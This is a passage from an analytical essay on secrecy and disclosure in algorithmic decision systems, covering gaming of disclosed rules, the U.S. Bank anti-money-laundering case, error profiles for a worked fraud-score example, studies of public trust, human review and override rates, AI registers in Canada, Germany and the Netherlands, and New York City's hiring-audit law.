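1. The system relies on a loose proxy for what the deployer cares about.
2. The disclosed details concern something that people can change.
3. Changing it costs them less than they would gain.
4. The change makes them look more eligible without making them so.

People cannot change their age or past convictions to game a system, and outsiders cannot alter its training data or target, so an operator can reveal a lot without making the system easier to game. Accurate proxies also tend to be hard to fake. If a charity hires people who have volunteered ten hours a week for five years, few applicants who are not committed to the work will put in the time just to get the job. Asking for a single ten-hour stint would attract many pretenders, but it would be a poor test of commitment even if nobody gamed it. The exception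 is an accurate proxy that relies on a habit people can easily drop. For example, visits to a gang's hideout may identify its members very well until the gang finds out that visits are being tracked and moves.

Cofone and Strandburg argue in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* that blanket claims that disclosure leads to gaming are overblown. Field evidence supports their argument only in part. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) ran an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya, using an app that recorded their phone use and paid them according to what it inferred. Some participants, for example, could earn up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app guessed that they had a high income. The researchers varied how much participants knew about the rule the app used. Disclosure reduced the performance of standard models by an average of 23%.

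A model designed to account for gaming lost only about 8%. It gave less weight to behaviour that people could change easily, such as sending texts, and more to behaviour that was harder to fake. The participants had been offered money to fool the app and risked nothing by trying, whereas lying to a benefits agency can be a crime. But Björkegren and colleagues also cite gaming outside experiments. After Colombia showed local officials how it decided eligibility for a welfare programme, manipulation reached the equivalent of 7% of the national health and social security budget.

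Disclosure can also improve behaviour on balance. Italy told small firms and self-employed people how much revenue they had to declare to reduce their risk of a tax audit. Di Gregorio and Paradisi (2022), in *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance*, studied more than 26 million files and found that declarations bunched just above these thresholds, which is consistent with taxpayers gaming them. Yet they estimate that declared revenues were 6.3–7.7% higher on average than if the thresholds had been secret.

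The two results are compatible. If the threshold is €90,000, a shopkeeper who would have declared €80,000 has a reason to declare more, and one who would have declared €100,000 has a reason to declare less. The total depends on which kind of shopkeeper is more common. The estimate comes from a model of what firms would have done under secrecy, not from a trial. In a later version of the paper, Di Gregorio, Paradisi and Sartori work out when an announced threshold does better than a secret audit rule, so the Italian result may not hold in other countries.

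### When disclosure would give away a trade secret

The social case for trade secrets is that companies will invest less in new products if rivals can copy them at once. Cofone and Strandburg think this case is often weak for decision systems. When an agency builds its own software, taxpayers have already paid for the work. When it commissions software from a vendor, the price can cover the cost of development. The case is stronger for a product that a vendor sells to many customers, such as Bamboo Health's NarxCare.

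Even where a vendor has good reason for secrecy, the secrecy may last too long. A competitor can usually buy a rival's product and take it apart, or invent something similar independently. This is harder with a lending model, because the competitor sees neither the model nor most of its decisions, and may have no access to comparable data. The vendor could therefore keep its advantage long after recovering its investment. Buyers may also be unable to judge the software's quality even after years of use, in which case secrecy can reward a vendor for a product that doesn't work.

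A vendor can protect some of its investment in other ways, such as patents, copyright and confidentiality agreements with inspectors. The EU's top court rejected a general exclusion for business secrets and left a regulator or judge to weigh the competing interests in each case.

### Money laundering and the regulator

Anti-money-laundering software is the strongest case for keeping a rule secret from the people it checks. Banks use it to search transactions for signs of crime, and staff investigate the alerts and report suspicious activity to the authorities. Suppose the software raises an alert when a customer deposits more than $9,000 in cash in a week. A launderer who knew this could easily deposit $8,900 instead, and the money would still come from crime, so all four conditions for gaming are met.

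A new European Union regulation forbids banks from telling customers that a transaction is being assessed as suspicious or has been reported. The ban covers the investigation rather than the software's settings, but a warning would help a launderer much as knowing the settings would. Banks may still share this information with supervisors. If a bank uses automation in deciding to refuse a customer or close their account, a human must play a meaningful part, and the customer can request an explanation and challenge the decision. Customers cannot use these rights to request an explanation of a suspicion report or challenge it, so an innocent customer may never learn what went wrong, which makes it more important for someone else to check the software.

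U.S. Bank kept its supervisor from doing so. According to the *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, the bank limited the number of alerts its software produced so that it could employ fewer investigators. It had only 30 in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. Staff tested the limits by investigating a sample of transactions just below the cut-off for an alert. In November 2011 they concluded that, on average, half the transactions they reviewed over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report. The bank stopped the tests in April 2012 and kept the limits.

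Bank officials deliberately hid the limits from the OCC, whose examiner had repeatedly warned against basing the amount of monitoring on the size of the staff. In February 2018, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* that the bank's parent company would accept responsibility and pay $528 million. When the bank re-examined six months of transactions, it generated 24,179 more alerts and filed 2,121 more reports.

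The risk that money launderers would game these limits did not justify hiding them from the OCC, which had no reason to game them and could keep them confidential. Sharing them would have raised the risk of a leak, but U.S. Bank's secrecy had let thousands of suspicious transactions go unreported. An operator has a good claim to withhold a detail from people who could misuse it, provided that a competent overseer can still see it.

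### Why operators should not decide alone

Economists would call this a principal-agent problem. A principal relies on an agent who knows more about the work and has their own interests, as a homeowner relies on a builder. Cofone and Strandburg argue that the public is the principal of anyone who builds or runs a system that makes important decisions about people. Officials are commonly viewed this way, and Cofone and Strandburg extend the idea to lenders, employers and landlords because laws against discrimination and unfair treatment require them to serve some public purposes.

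Cofone and Strandburg's argument depends only on the claim that these firms have legal duties, can save money by neglecting them and know much more than outsiders about whether they have done so. A lender could fairly object to being called the public's agent, since obeying the law does not make it one, any more than obeying a speed limit makes a driver one, but the argument does not depend on that label. Cofone and Strandburg also accept that the proper scope of such duties is contentious.

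An agent in this position may spend too little on accuracy because nobody can tell how much better the system could have been. It may also concentrate on avoiding the errors that would embarrass it. Officials can expect blame if a defendant they release reoffends, but few people notice a defendant they detained needlessly. If someone later asks to inspect the system, the agent has a motive to exaggerate the risks of disclosure, since an inspection would expose these choices. Cofone and Strandburg conclude that operators should not have the final say on what to reveal.

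### From error profile to burden of proof

One proposal would first require operators to publish an error profile, which shows how a system's errors are split between false positives and false negatives, and between groups of people. Operators would also publish how they calculated the profile and how decisions were distributed across groups. For broad categories, these figures do not seem to help cheats evade the system or competitors copy it, but a very detailed profile could be risky. If an agency revealed that it catches only 5% of people who hide a partner's income, fraudsters would learn that this kind of fraud usually goes undetected.

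If the profile looks suspicious, the operator must justify it or, failing that, reveal more in stages. One warning sign is that the system errs mostly in the more harmful direction. Refusing food aid to a hungry family is almost certainly worse than giving it to one that could manage without, so an operator whose system mostly makes the first mistake needs a good explanation. Another warning sign is that the errors differ between groups. COMPAS had similar overall error rates for Black and White defendants, but it wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants.

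How much more the operator should reveal depends on the quality of the proxy:

| Quality | Likely reason for it | Strength of the case for secrecy | What to disclose, and to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| High: few errors of either kind in any group | The operator did its job | Gaming is rarely a danger, but a vendor may have a valuable secret | Usually everything to the public if no commercial secret is at stake; otherwise enough to help others improve on it |
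| Moderate | A sensible compromise on cost, or neglect, especially if errors are lopsided or differ between groups | Either ground may be real, but the operator must explain why | Details that people cannot game to the public; the rest to an auditor, expert agency or court |
| Low: many errors of both kinds | Neglect, unless a rough first cut is good enough | Weak, as there is little accuracy to lose and little worth copying | Nearly everything, to the public |

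The advice on low-quality proxies goes too far. When U.S. Bank re-examined its transactions, it filed about one report for every 11 additional alerts. A system can raise mostly false alarms and still find thousands of suspicious transactions, many of which it would miss if launderers knew the thresholds. Poor accuracy is a strong reason to let a regulator inspect a system, but it does not always justify publishing the details.

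### A fraud score with 600 flags

Suppose a benefits agency checks 10,000 claimants, of whom 200 are committing fraud. Its score flags 600 people:

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 480 | 600 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 9,320 | 9,400 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The score is wrong in 80% of its flags (480 / 600) and misses 40% of the fraud (80 / 200). But it wrongly flags only 4.9% of honest claimants (480 / 9,800), and it is right about 94.4% of all claimants. An agency that wanted its score to count as high quality could advertise the 94.4% figure, although a score that flagged nobody would be right about 98% of claimants. Cofone and Strandburg leave it to each society to decide which error rates are acceptable, so a regulator would have to specify the rates in advance.

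The score has some value, since a flagged claimant is ten times as likely as the average claimant to be committing fraud. The agency might argue that publishing it would help fraudsters avoid detection. Cofone and Strandburg would ask why an agency with that concern accepted a score that already misses 40% of fraudsters.

Now suppose the claimants belong to two groups, each with 4,900 honest members. The score wrongly flags 120 honest people in group A and 360 in group B, which gives false positive rates of 2.4% and 7.3%. An honest person in group B is three times as likely to face an investigation. This is a good reason to demand an explanation, but it does not show what is wrong with the score, or even how reliable a flag is in each group. That depends on where the 200 fraudsters are:

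| If the fraudsters are divided | Correct flags in group A | Correct flags in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 in A and 150 in B | 30 of 150 (20%) | 90 of 450 (20%) |
| 100 in each | 60 of 180 (33%) | 60 of 420 (14%) |

In both rows, the score catches 60% of the fraud in each group. In the first row, a flag is equally reliable for both groups, but group B has more fraud and its honest members are flagged more often. In the second row, both groups have the same amount of fraud, but a flag on someone in group B is much more likely to be wrong.

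Neither row shows the cause. The score might use nationality, or it might treat frequent changes of address as suspicious when people in group B move more often for innocent reasons. The agency might also hold more data about group B. Cofone and Strandburg describe this problem in software that predicts child abuse from records that are more often available for poor families.

### What an error profile can miss

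The agency in this example would not normally know about the 80 fraudsters it missed. If it investigated only the people it flagged, it would find 120 cases and could easily believe it had found nearly all of them. It could estimate the rest by investigating 940 of the 9,400 unflagged claimants at random. On average it would find eight cases, implying 80 in total. But by chance it could easily find as few as three or as many as 14, so its estimate might range from 30 to 140. A larger sample would be more precise but would put more honest people through an investigation.

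Some operators cannot check their errors in this way. A lender could approve a few risky applicants to see whether they repay, but a court cannot release dangerous defendants as an experiment. Cofone and Strandburg reply that an operator who cannot produce an error profile for an important system has not met a minimum standard, and that requiring operators to publish one would force them to collect better data. Their argument is persuasive when the operator never tried to measure the outcome, but less so when nobody could have measured it.

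They add that a regulator can still compare decisions across groups and presume a problem if the differences are large. In the example, the score flags about 3% of group A and 9% of group B if most of the fraud is in B, and about 4% and 8% if the fraud is evenly divided. The two results are too similar for a regulator to tell which is true. The regulator could justifiably ask the agency for an explanation, but could not conclude that the score is biased.

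The agency may not know who belongs to which group either. It would then see only the overall false positive rate of 4.9%. It could guess people's groups from their names or addresses, but mistakes would hide some of the difference between the groups' rates. If it put a random 20% of honest people from each group in the wrong one, the rates would appear to be 3.4% and 6.4% instead of 2.4% and 7.3%.

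Error rates also do not show which inputs a system uses. Even if the rates were the same for every group, an inspector would still have to check separately for a forbidden input such as nationality. The rates can also mislead if the operator measures errors against the wrong target, as with the care software that looked fair when researchers checked it against cost. Cofone and Strandburg partly address these problems by suggesting that operators could be required to disclose their data sources and objectives from the start.

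Operators would usually calculate their own profiles, and U.S. Bank abandoned its tests when the results were inconvenient. An outside auditor could repeat the calculation without revealing the formula. Cofone and Strandburg warn that auditors can also have conflicts of interest, so it matters who pays them.

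## Do people stop accepting systems they cannot see into?

An operator could satisfy an independent auditor and still lose the confidence of the people its system scores. To test whether opacity makes people less willing to accept a system as legitimate, researchers mostly use vignettes, which are short made-up stories about a decision. They randomly assign people versions that differ in some detail, such as whether an applicant gets an explanation, and compare the average ratings.

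### Access or explanation

An agency can let people inspect its algorithm, or it can tell them why the algorithm reached a decision. Grimmelikhuijsen's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023) tested the two separately, using a refused visa application and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explanations increased trust more than access did, and some of the benefit extended to the human official involved. But the effects were not consistent across the two cases.

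Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025), in *A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"*, repeated the original experiments in China. According to FORRT's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, they confirmed that explanations raise trust but found that access mattered too. So it would be rash to conclude from the original experiments alone that access does little for trust.

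Explanations may also have only a small effect. Boulu-Reshef and Louafi (2026), in *Explaining Algorithms*, showed descriptions of six systems, including ones used in health, employment and public services, to nationally representative samples in France, Germany and Italy. Adding a non-technical explanation made people modestly more willing to let the systems decide. The explanation worked mainly by improving their attitudes to the systems, and privacy concerns persisted.

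*Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices* (Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi, 2026) found that explaining a recommendation to real customers did not make them more likely to accept it. In a randomised trial on the website of a French robo-adviser, a company whose software recommends investments, some clients saw charts explaining their recommended risk level and others saw the usual screen. These clients had chosen the service and could pick a different portfolio, so the result may not apply to someone denied a benefit by an agency.

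### Importance, oversight and outcomes

Waldman and Martin (2022), in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, studied public decisions ranging from which potholes to fix to which prisoners to parole. In the United States, 294 people rated decisions by a computer program and 305 rated decisions by humans. Each person read 30 vignettes and used a slider from −100 to +100 to show how far they agreed that each decision was legitimate.

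People were less accepting of the program when more was at stake. Its average rating was 1.9 for potholes and −13.5 for parole. Error rates and oversight made a larger difference:

| What the vignette stated | Average rating of the program's decisions |
|---|---|
| 10% of decisions were wrong | 17.7 |
| 30% were wrong | −9.2 |
| 50% were wrong | −25.6 |
| No notice to citizens and no oversight | −26.4 |
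| Notice that a program makes the decision | −3.9 |
| A professional hired to oversee the decision | 8.9 |

Human decisions received an average rating of −8.7, well below the rating for the program overseen by a professional. But the vignettes about human decisions never mentioned oversight, so the comparison is unfair to the humans. The participants came from an online marketplace for paid tasks, and about half were under 35, so the ratings are a better guide to which details matter than to what Americans in general think.

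The same researchers studied private firms in nine further surveys, each of 384 to 538 Americans. Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, found that a bad outcome for the person concerned, such as not getting a job, lowered the rating by 43.9 points when the vignettes varied only the type of decision and its outcome. The chance to appeal to a review board raised the average rating of bad outcomes from −4.1 to 17.9, but made no significant difference to the rating of good ones.

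Other safeguards did little to improve ratings of firms' decisions. Telling people that the firm had assessed the system's impact never worked significantly better than telling them only that a program had made the decision, and sometimes worked slightly worse. Human oversight had raised ratings of public decisions by 11 points over such notice, but it didn't help firms and lowered their rating by 6.5 points in one survey. The vignettes differed in several ways, so it isn't clear whether people want different safeguards from firms and governments or were responding to something else in the stories.

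### A system that the agency cannot check

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, came closer to testing a monitoring gap. They asked 1,198 people in the UK to read three vignettes each, about tax, welfare and bail. Some versions described humans doing the work, and others described an AI system doing it faster and more consistently. Further versions described the same benefits but added a paragraph about a problem. In the opacity version, the vendor refused to reveal how it had trained the AI, and even officials did not know exactly how it reached decisions.

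Participants then rated their trust in government and their sense of losing control over its decisions, both on scales from 1 to 7:

| Version | Trust in government | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Humans do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI, benefits only | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI, opaque even to officials | 2.66 | 5.43 |
| AI, the state depends on it too much | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI, decisions hard to challenge | 2.76 | 5.36 |

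Wuttke and his co-authors compared each AI version with the human one, and by that measure opacity lowered trust by 0.55 points. But the opaque system had the same benefits as the second one in the table, and compared with that system, the added paragraph lowered trust by about one point. This supports the earlier finding that people care about oversight even when a system offers clear advantages.

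It is weaker evidence about opacity alone, because the same paragraph included concerns that the AI might be biased against certain groups, and some participants may have reacted mainly to those. The other two problems lowered trust nearly as much, so people may simply have been responding to a serious warning about AI.

### Canada's visa triage system

Canada's immigration department uses a model to sort temporary visa applications from people abroad. The model separates simple cases from complex ones and can find some applicants eligible, but only an officer can refuse an application. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the government's documents on the system with 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about moving to or visiting Canada.

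The government disclosed quite a lot. In its impact assessment, it answered 65 questions about risk and 41 about precautions. The assessment rates the system's overall impact as moderate, but its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". A peer review by the National Research Council, a government research body, identifies the model as a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple tests. The reviewers suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain.

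However, only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for a long written answer. The assessment gives little detail about which facts the model uses or how the sorting affects an application. Many supporting documents, such as those on bias testing, are not public. The department also hides the model's rules and analysis from its officers to avoid influencing their judgement. An officer who refuses a visa therefore cannot tell the applicant how the model classified the case.

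Applicants tried to work out the criteria by comparing their experiences. According to one post, a friend had C$1,500 for a stopover of about four hours, but his refusal letter said he did not have enough money. Forum members advised each other to show that they owned property, include a letter from their employer and avoid any hint that they wanted to stay in Canada. They asked whether a US visa would speed up the process. They also used each other's waiting times to correct the official estimate. One person reported an answer after 270 days, and another expected to wait 400.

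The documents and the applicants were mostly concerned with different things:

| Subject | What the government documents cover | What applicants wanted to know |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | The type of model, and how developers tested and recorded it | How much money or proof of ties to home is enough |
| Fairness | Bias testing, with explicit attention to gender | Whether nationality or past visas affect the result |
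| Harm | Moderate, reversible effects | How long they will wait, and what they may miss |

The last difference can matter a lot to a family. One woman wanted her parents with her when she gave birth in November, but the department had already refused them visas once. An approval after the birth would reverse the refusal, but too late for her parents to help her at the birth.

Publishing the decision tree would answer only some of these questions, because officers make the final decisions. Applicants would probably learn more from a refusal letter that gave the amount of money the officer had expected to see. People still tailored their applications despite the secrecy, but they had to guess how. Das and colleagues warn that this guesswork may encourage applicants to misrepresent their circumstances, which would give officers more to check and could delay later applicants.

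People posting on Reddit usually asked how to improve an application instead of disputing the department's right to refuse it, so the posts do not show that applicants had rejected the system. They may have accepted that right, or they may have seen no point in arguing with the only body that could give them a visa. They also rarely mentioned an algorithm, and only about 5% of the posts belonged to topics specific to temporary visas, so much of their frustration may have been with officers' vague letters. People who post on Reddit may also not be typical applicants.

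### What people know when they answer

Low awareness is also a problem for the experiments, because researchers have to tell people about secrecy to find out how they react to it. Waldman and Martin's participants read that the organisation neither notified citizens nor provided oversight. But people affected by a hidden system such as SyRI may never hear of it, and so have no reason to stop accepting it.

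People can also react differently to an imagined decision than to a real one. Wuttke and colleagues asked about participants' trust in their actual government right after an invented story, and the effect may have faded within hours. The trial with the French robo-adviser shows that a benefit found in surveys may not appear when people make real choices.

In real decisions, a favourable result also makes people more likely to accept the system. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), a study of group decisions made with the help of AI, one participant said, "when it passed, great; when it fails, I question legitimacy". Others were more willing to abide by a result when they could see a good reason for it, whether or not they agreed. A survey of everyone who applied for a benefit could therefore show high trust mainly because most applicants got it. Surveying successful and unsuccessful applicants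 separately would help to show whether they trusted the process itself.

Studies are difficult to compare because they measure different things, such as whether people rate a decision as legitimate, trust the government or follow an investment recommendation. An explanation might affect one of these but not the others. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites an earlier review of 83 papers on trust in AI-assisted decisions, which found that many defined trust incompletely or not at all.

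### Trust in systems that nobody can check

People may accept a system that its overseers cannot check. Waldman and Martin's vignettes said that an organisation had hired a professional to oversee the program, but not whether this person could see the program's reasons or correct its mistakes. The ratings still rose. Participants may have assumed that the overseer was effective, which might not be true in a real agency.

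Explanations can have a similar effect. *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (2021), an early summary of two experiments on police software, reports that explanations greatly increased trust but that the type of explanation made little difference. The published version, *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2024), suggests that people may be responding to the visible effort to explain. *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* reports that merely knowing an explanation is available can make consumers think they understand an algorithm and rely on it without good reason.

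High trust is therefore evidence that people accept a system as legitimate, but not that its deployer is staying within its authority. A regulator that judged agencies by their trust ratings would reward them for sending reassuring letters and appointing overseers with impressive titles, even if nobody could inspect the system. The regulator would still need evidence about the system's inputs, target and errors.

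### When disclosure lowers trust

Disclosure can also reduce acceptance by revealing a real fault. In Martin and Waldman's surveys, decisions with good outcomes had an average rating of 33.2. When people learned that the decision was partly based on race, the average was −34.2, and an appeal process raised it only to −24.6. A firm that secretly used race could therefore protect its reputation by saying nothing, because disclosure would make it lose the approval even of people who thought the outcome was good.

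Error rates create the same incentive. By Waldman and Martin's figures, an agency that falsely reported an error rate of 10% instead of 30% could gain about 27 points. Its decisions would be no better, and people would have lost the information they needed to object.

People can also lose trust in a system without finding a fault in it. The Living Library describes an experiment by Kizilcec in which software adjusted the marks students had given each other. A paragraph explaining the process raised trust. Students who also saw their raw marks and the exact adjustments trusted the process no more than those who had been told very little, and sometimes less. The extra detail may have confused them, or they may have disliked seeing how the software had changed their marks.

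An agency whose ratings fall after a disclosure should therefore find out what people learned from it. If they discovered that the system uses race or makes many mistakes, their loss of trust is justified, and the agency should fix the system. If they misunderstood a sound decision, as may have happened with the Apple Card, the agency needs to explain it better. Surveys would be more useful if researchers first told people how often the system is wrong and who can inspect it, then asked whether they accept it.

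## Which measures let overseers see, and do they work?

Someone has to find out how often a system is wrong before anyone can tell the public. For this, laws and policies rely mainly on human review of individual decisions, explanations, public registers, compulsory audits, and logs that outsiders can inspect. These measures reveal different things to different people. For instance, an official who reviews one refusal may spot a wrong income figure but is unlikely to notice that the system makes the same mistake across a whole district.

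### Human review

Many policies let a government use an algorithm as long as a person oversees the algorithm's decisions. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 such policies. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

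Green objects that most research suggests people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Green also argues that because the policies rely on officials to do this well, an official's signature can make a faulty system look safe and shift the blame for its mistakes from the vendor and the agency to the official.

Some reviewers defer too much, a tendency called automation bias. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often detain defendants whom software recommends releasing. Several studies also found that judges treated Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same risk score. In a more encouraging case that Green cites, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Human review can therefore work, but a law requiring it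 does not ensure that it will.

The European Data Protection Supervisor monitors how EU institutions use personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists false assumptions behind many oversight schemes, such as that reviewers have the time, training and authority to disagree. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could change someone's category, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or banned changes.

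Reviewers may also share their employer's priorities. The EDPS describes an experiment with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, who were no more likely to follow a fair system's recommendations than an unfair one's. They tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

### What an override rate can show

Overseers can check whether human review is real by counting how often reviewers overrule the system. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence in Spain, which found that police followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. That rate could mean that police deferred to the software or that the software was usually right.

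The rate alone cannot settle which. Suppose a system makes 2,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 of them wrong:

| Reviewer | Decisions overruled | Errors corrected | New errors | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Catches every error | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Overrules at random | 100 | 5 | 95 | 190 |

The perfect reviewer and the random one both agree with the system 95% of the time, but the random one does more harm than a reviewer who approves every decision. To tell the perfect reviewer from the random one, an overseer has to recheck a sample of decisions, including some that the reviewer accepted.

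A very low override rate is more informative if the overseer already knows how often the system is wrong. If the system makes mistakes in 5% of cases and reviewers overrule it in only 0.1%, they are missing at least 98 of every 100 errors.

Agencies can also test reviewers directly. Some airport X-ray machines insert images of fictional weapons and immediately show screeners whether they caught them. A benefits agency could add invented files containing known mistakes to its caseworkers' queues. It could also ask caseworkers to record their own view before they see the software's recommendation. Either test requires a record of that recommendation, which was not on the list of measures Medicare planned to collect on its AI-assisted reviews.

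Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify the choice in writing, produce evidence that its reviewers can do what it expects of them, and obtain public approval. This would slow adoption, but the agency could get much of the evidence cheaply by testing its staff on old cases whose correct outcome it already knows.

### When a British official signs

Since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the UK GDPR has provided safeguards for people subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. They can receive information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. But *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) explains that these safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI advice materially influenced them.

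Suppose a council's software rates a family as low priority for housing. The safeguards apply if the software rejects the family automatically, but not if an officer studies the file, considers the rating and agrees with it. If the officer just clicks "approve", the family could argue that the human involvement was not meaningful, but they would need to know how the officer used the rating, just as a borrower relying on the SCHUFA ruling has to know how the bank used the score. The rule also gives organisations a reason to add a token reviewer, a danger that Green sees in any law limited to "solely" automated decisions.

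Huq argues that an older duty could fill part of the gap. In the *Tameside* case of 1976, the education secretary had ordered a council to go ahead with a plan to replace its grammar schools. He had not found out whether the council could select grammar school pupils without its teachers' help. Lord Diplock said that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. Huq reasons that an official who relies heavily on an AI recommendation must therefore check whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as inquire into the facts of the case.

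This would make officials look for the information they lack, but it would do little to help the family in the example. The family would have to go to court, and the court would intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. Otherwise, the council decides how far to inquire.

### Do explanations help people catch errors?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing how a model works helps people notice when it goes wrong. In four experiments with 3,800 people, participants estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Some saw only the model's prediction, while others also saw its formula, a weighted sum of either two or eight facts about the flat. For nearly every flat, all of these groups saw the same prediction.

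People who saw the two-fact formula were better at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary flats they did not follow its predictions any more closely, although doing so would have improved their estimates.

The researchers also included a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was much too high. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who could not.

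People who could see the model's formula seem to have had too much to look at. When the researchers added a note pointing out that the flat was unusual, the difference between them and people who couldn't see the formula almost disappeared. The warning helped participants more than the formula did. People who could see the formula also corrected the model better in an experiment where everyone estimated the prices before seeing the model's estimates. The participants were members of the public, and a trained valuer might, without a warning, have noticed that the bathrooms were odd.

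Newer results depend on the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people visual puzzles. Their accuracy rose from 37% to about 50% when they saw the AI's answer. Adding an explanation made them more confident but no more accurate.

The same researchers gave other participants logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and chose questions so that the AI was right 60% of the time. A participant's accuracy then depends on how often they accept the AI's right answers and how often they correct its wrong ones:

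AI's answer only: 0.6 × 62.5% + 0.4 × 27.5% = 48.5%

AI's answer and explanation: 0.6 × 89.2% + 0.4 × 47.5% = 72.5%

The explanations helped a great deal, but two-thirds of the improvement came from people accepting more right answers. People still failed to correct more than half of the wrong ones. Each group had only 20 people, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Professionals can miss errors too. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they used a biased AI that explained its results, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias.

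Reviewers may find the underlying evidence more useful than an explanation. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people whether they would rely on an AI's fact-checks or do more research. Participants most often named the source documents as useful, whether or not the AI was right. They used the documents less when they had a written explanation, but went back to them if the explanation seemed flawed. For a benefits officer, the equivalent would be the payslip behind an income figure.

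People may also skip explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that its researchers wrongly assumed participants would read every explanation in detail. An operator's explanation may not match how the system works. Smith (2025) argues in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems* that even an accurate account of why an agency refused one person's benefits may not reveal biased data or a vendor's influence.

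### What public registers leave out

A register tells people that a system exists, which they need to know before they can ask about it. Canada's government published its first federal AI register in November 2025, listing 409 systems at 42 organisations. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed every entry and found that 24.4% did not specify the system's data. Many entries describe what a tool does and how much time it should save, but few explain how staff learn to use it, and many don't mention that its results may be wrong.

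Canada's border agency uses a system called Fuzzy Search to flag high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system on the register. The system's entry gives almost no information about how officers treat a flag, so a traveller cannot tell whether a flag leads to a compulsory check or is only a hint.

Chinook, a tool the immigration department uses to process visa applications, does not appear by name in the register. Das and colleagues do not know whether the department left it out or listed it under another name. Canada has more than 200 federal departments and agencies, and those missing from the register may have no AI or may not have reported it.

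Germany has no compulsory national register. Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026), in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, checked two public databases there, including one in which federal agencies voluntarily describe their AI systems. In May 2026, that database covered 115 active systems and another 205 that agencies were planning or retiring. Its fields for data protection impact assessments were empty for every system the researchers analysed, with no reason given. Agencies may have done the assessments without publishing them, but outsiders cannot check whether they did.

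Evidence from the Netherlands is more mixed. A study that Peljto and colleagues cite found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered no systems, and only 5% of entries included an assessment of fundamental rights. Regulators and campaigners found the information of limited use. But filling in an entry made civil servants consider whether a system was justified and what its legal basis was. A register can therefore improve monitoring inside an agency even when outsiders learn little from it.

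Registers usually depend on self-reporting by the bodies they are meant to expose. New York City relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The EU is creating a database of high-risk systems, but entries on law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control will go in a non-public section.

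### New York City's hiring audits

For hiring software, New York City went further than a register. Under Local Law 144, employers may not use some automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote unless someone has audited those tools for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law in July 2023, according to its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

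The audit compares how often a tool selects people of different races and sexes. If it selects 11% of women and 14% of men, the ratio is 11 / 14, or about 0.79. American practitioners commonly treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that this measures only one kind of bias against a few groups. It does not measure how well the tool chooses workers. The rules also let the auditor decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

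Few employers published audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports only 19 in the law's first six months. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, cites research that found audits from 5% of covered employers, with passing ratios in 96% of those published. Because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, outsiders cannot tell how many of those that published no audit broke the law and how many had no tool to audit.

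The 96% figure may also overstate how many tools pass. Suppose 100 employers each audit one tool, and 80 of the tools pass. If 24 employers whose tools passed publish their results and only one whose tool failed does so, 96% of the public audits will show a pass, although a fifth of the tools failed.

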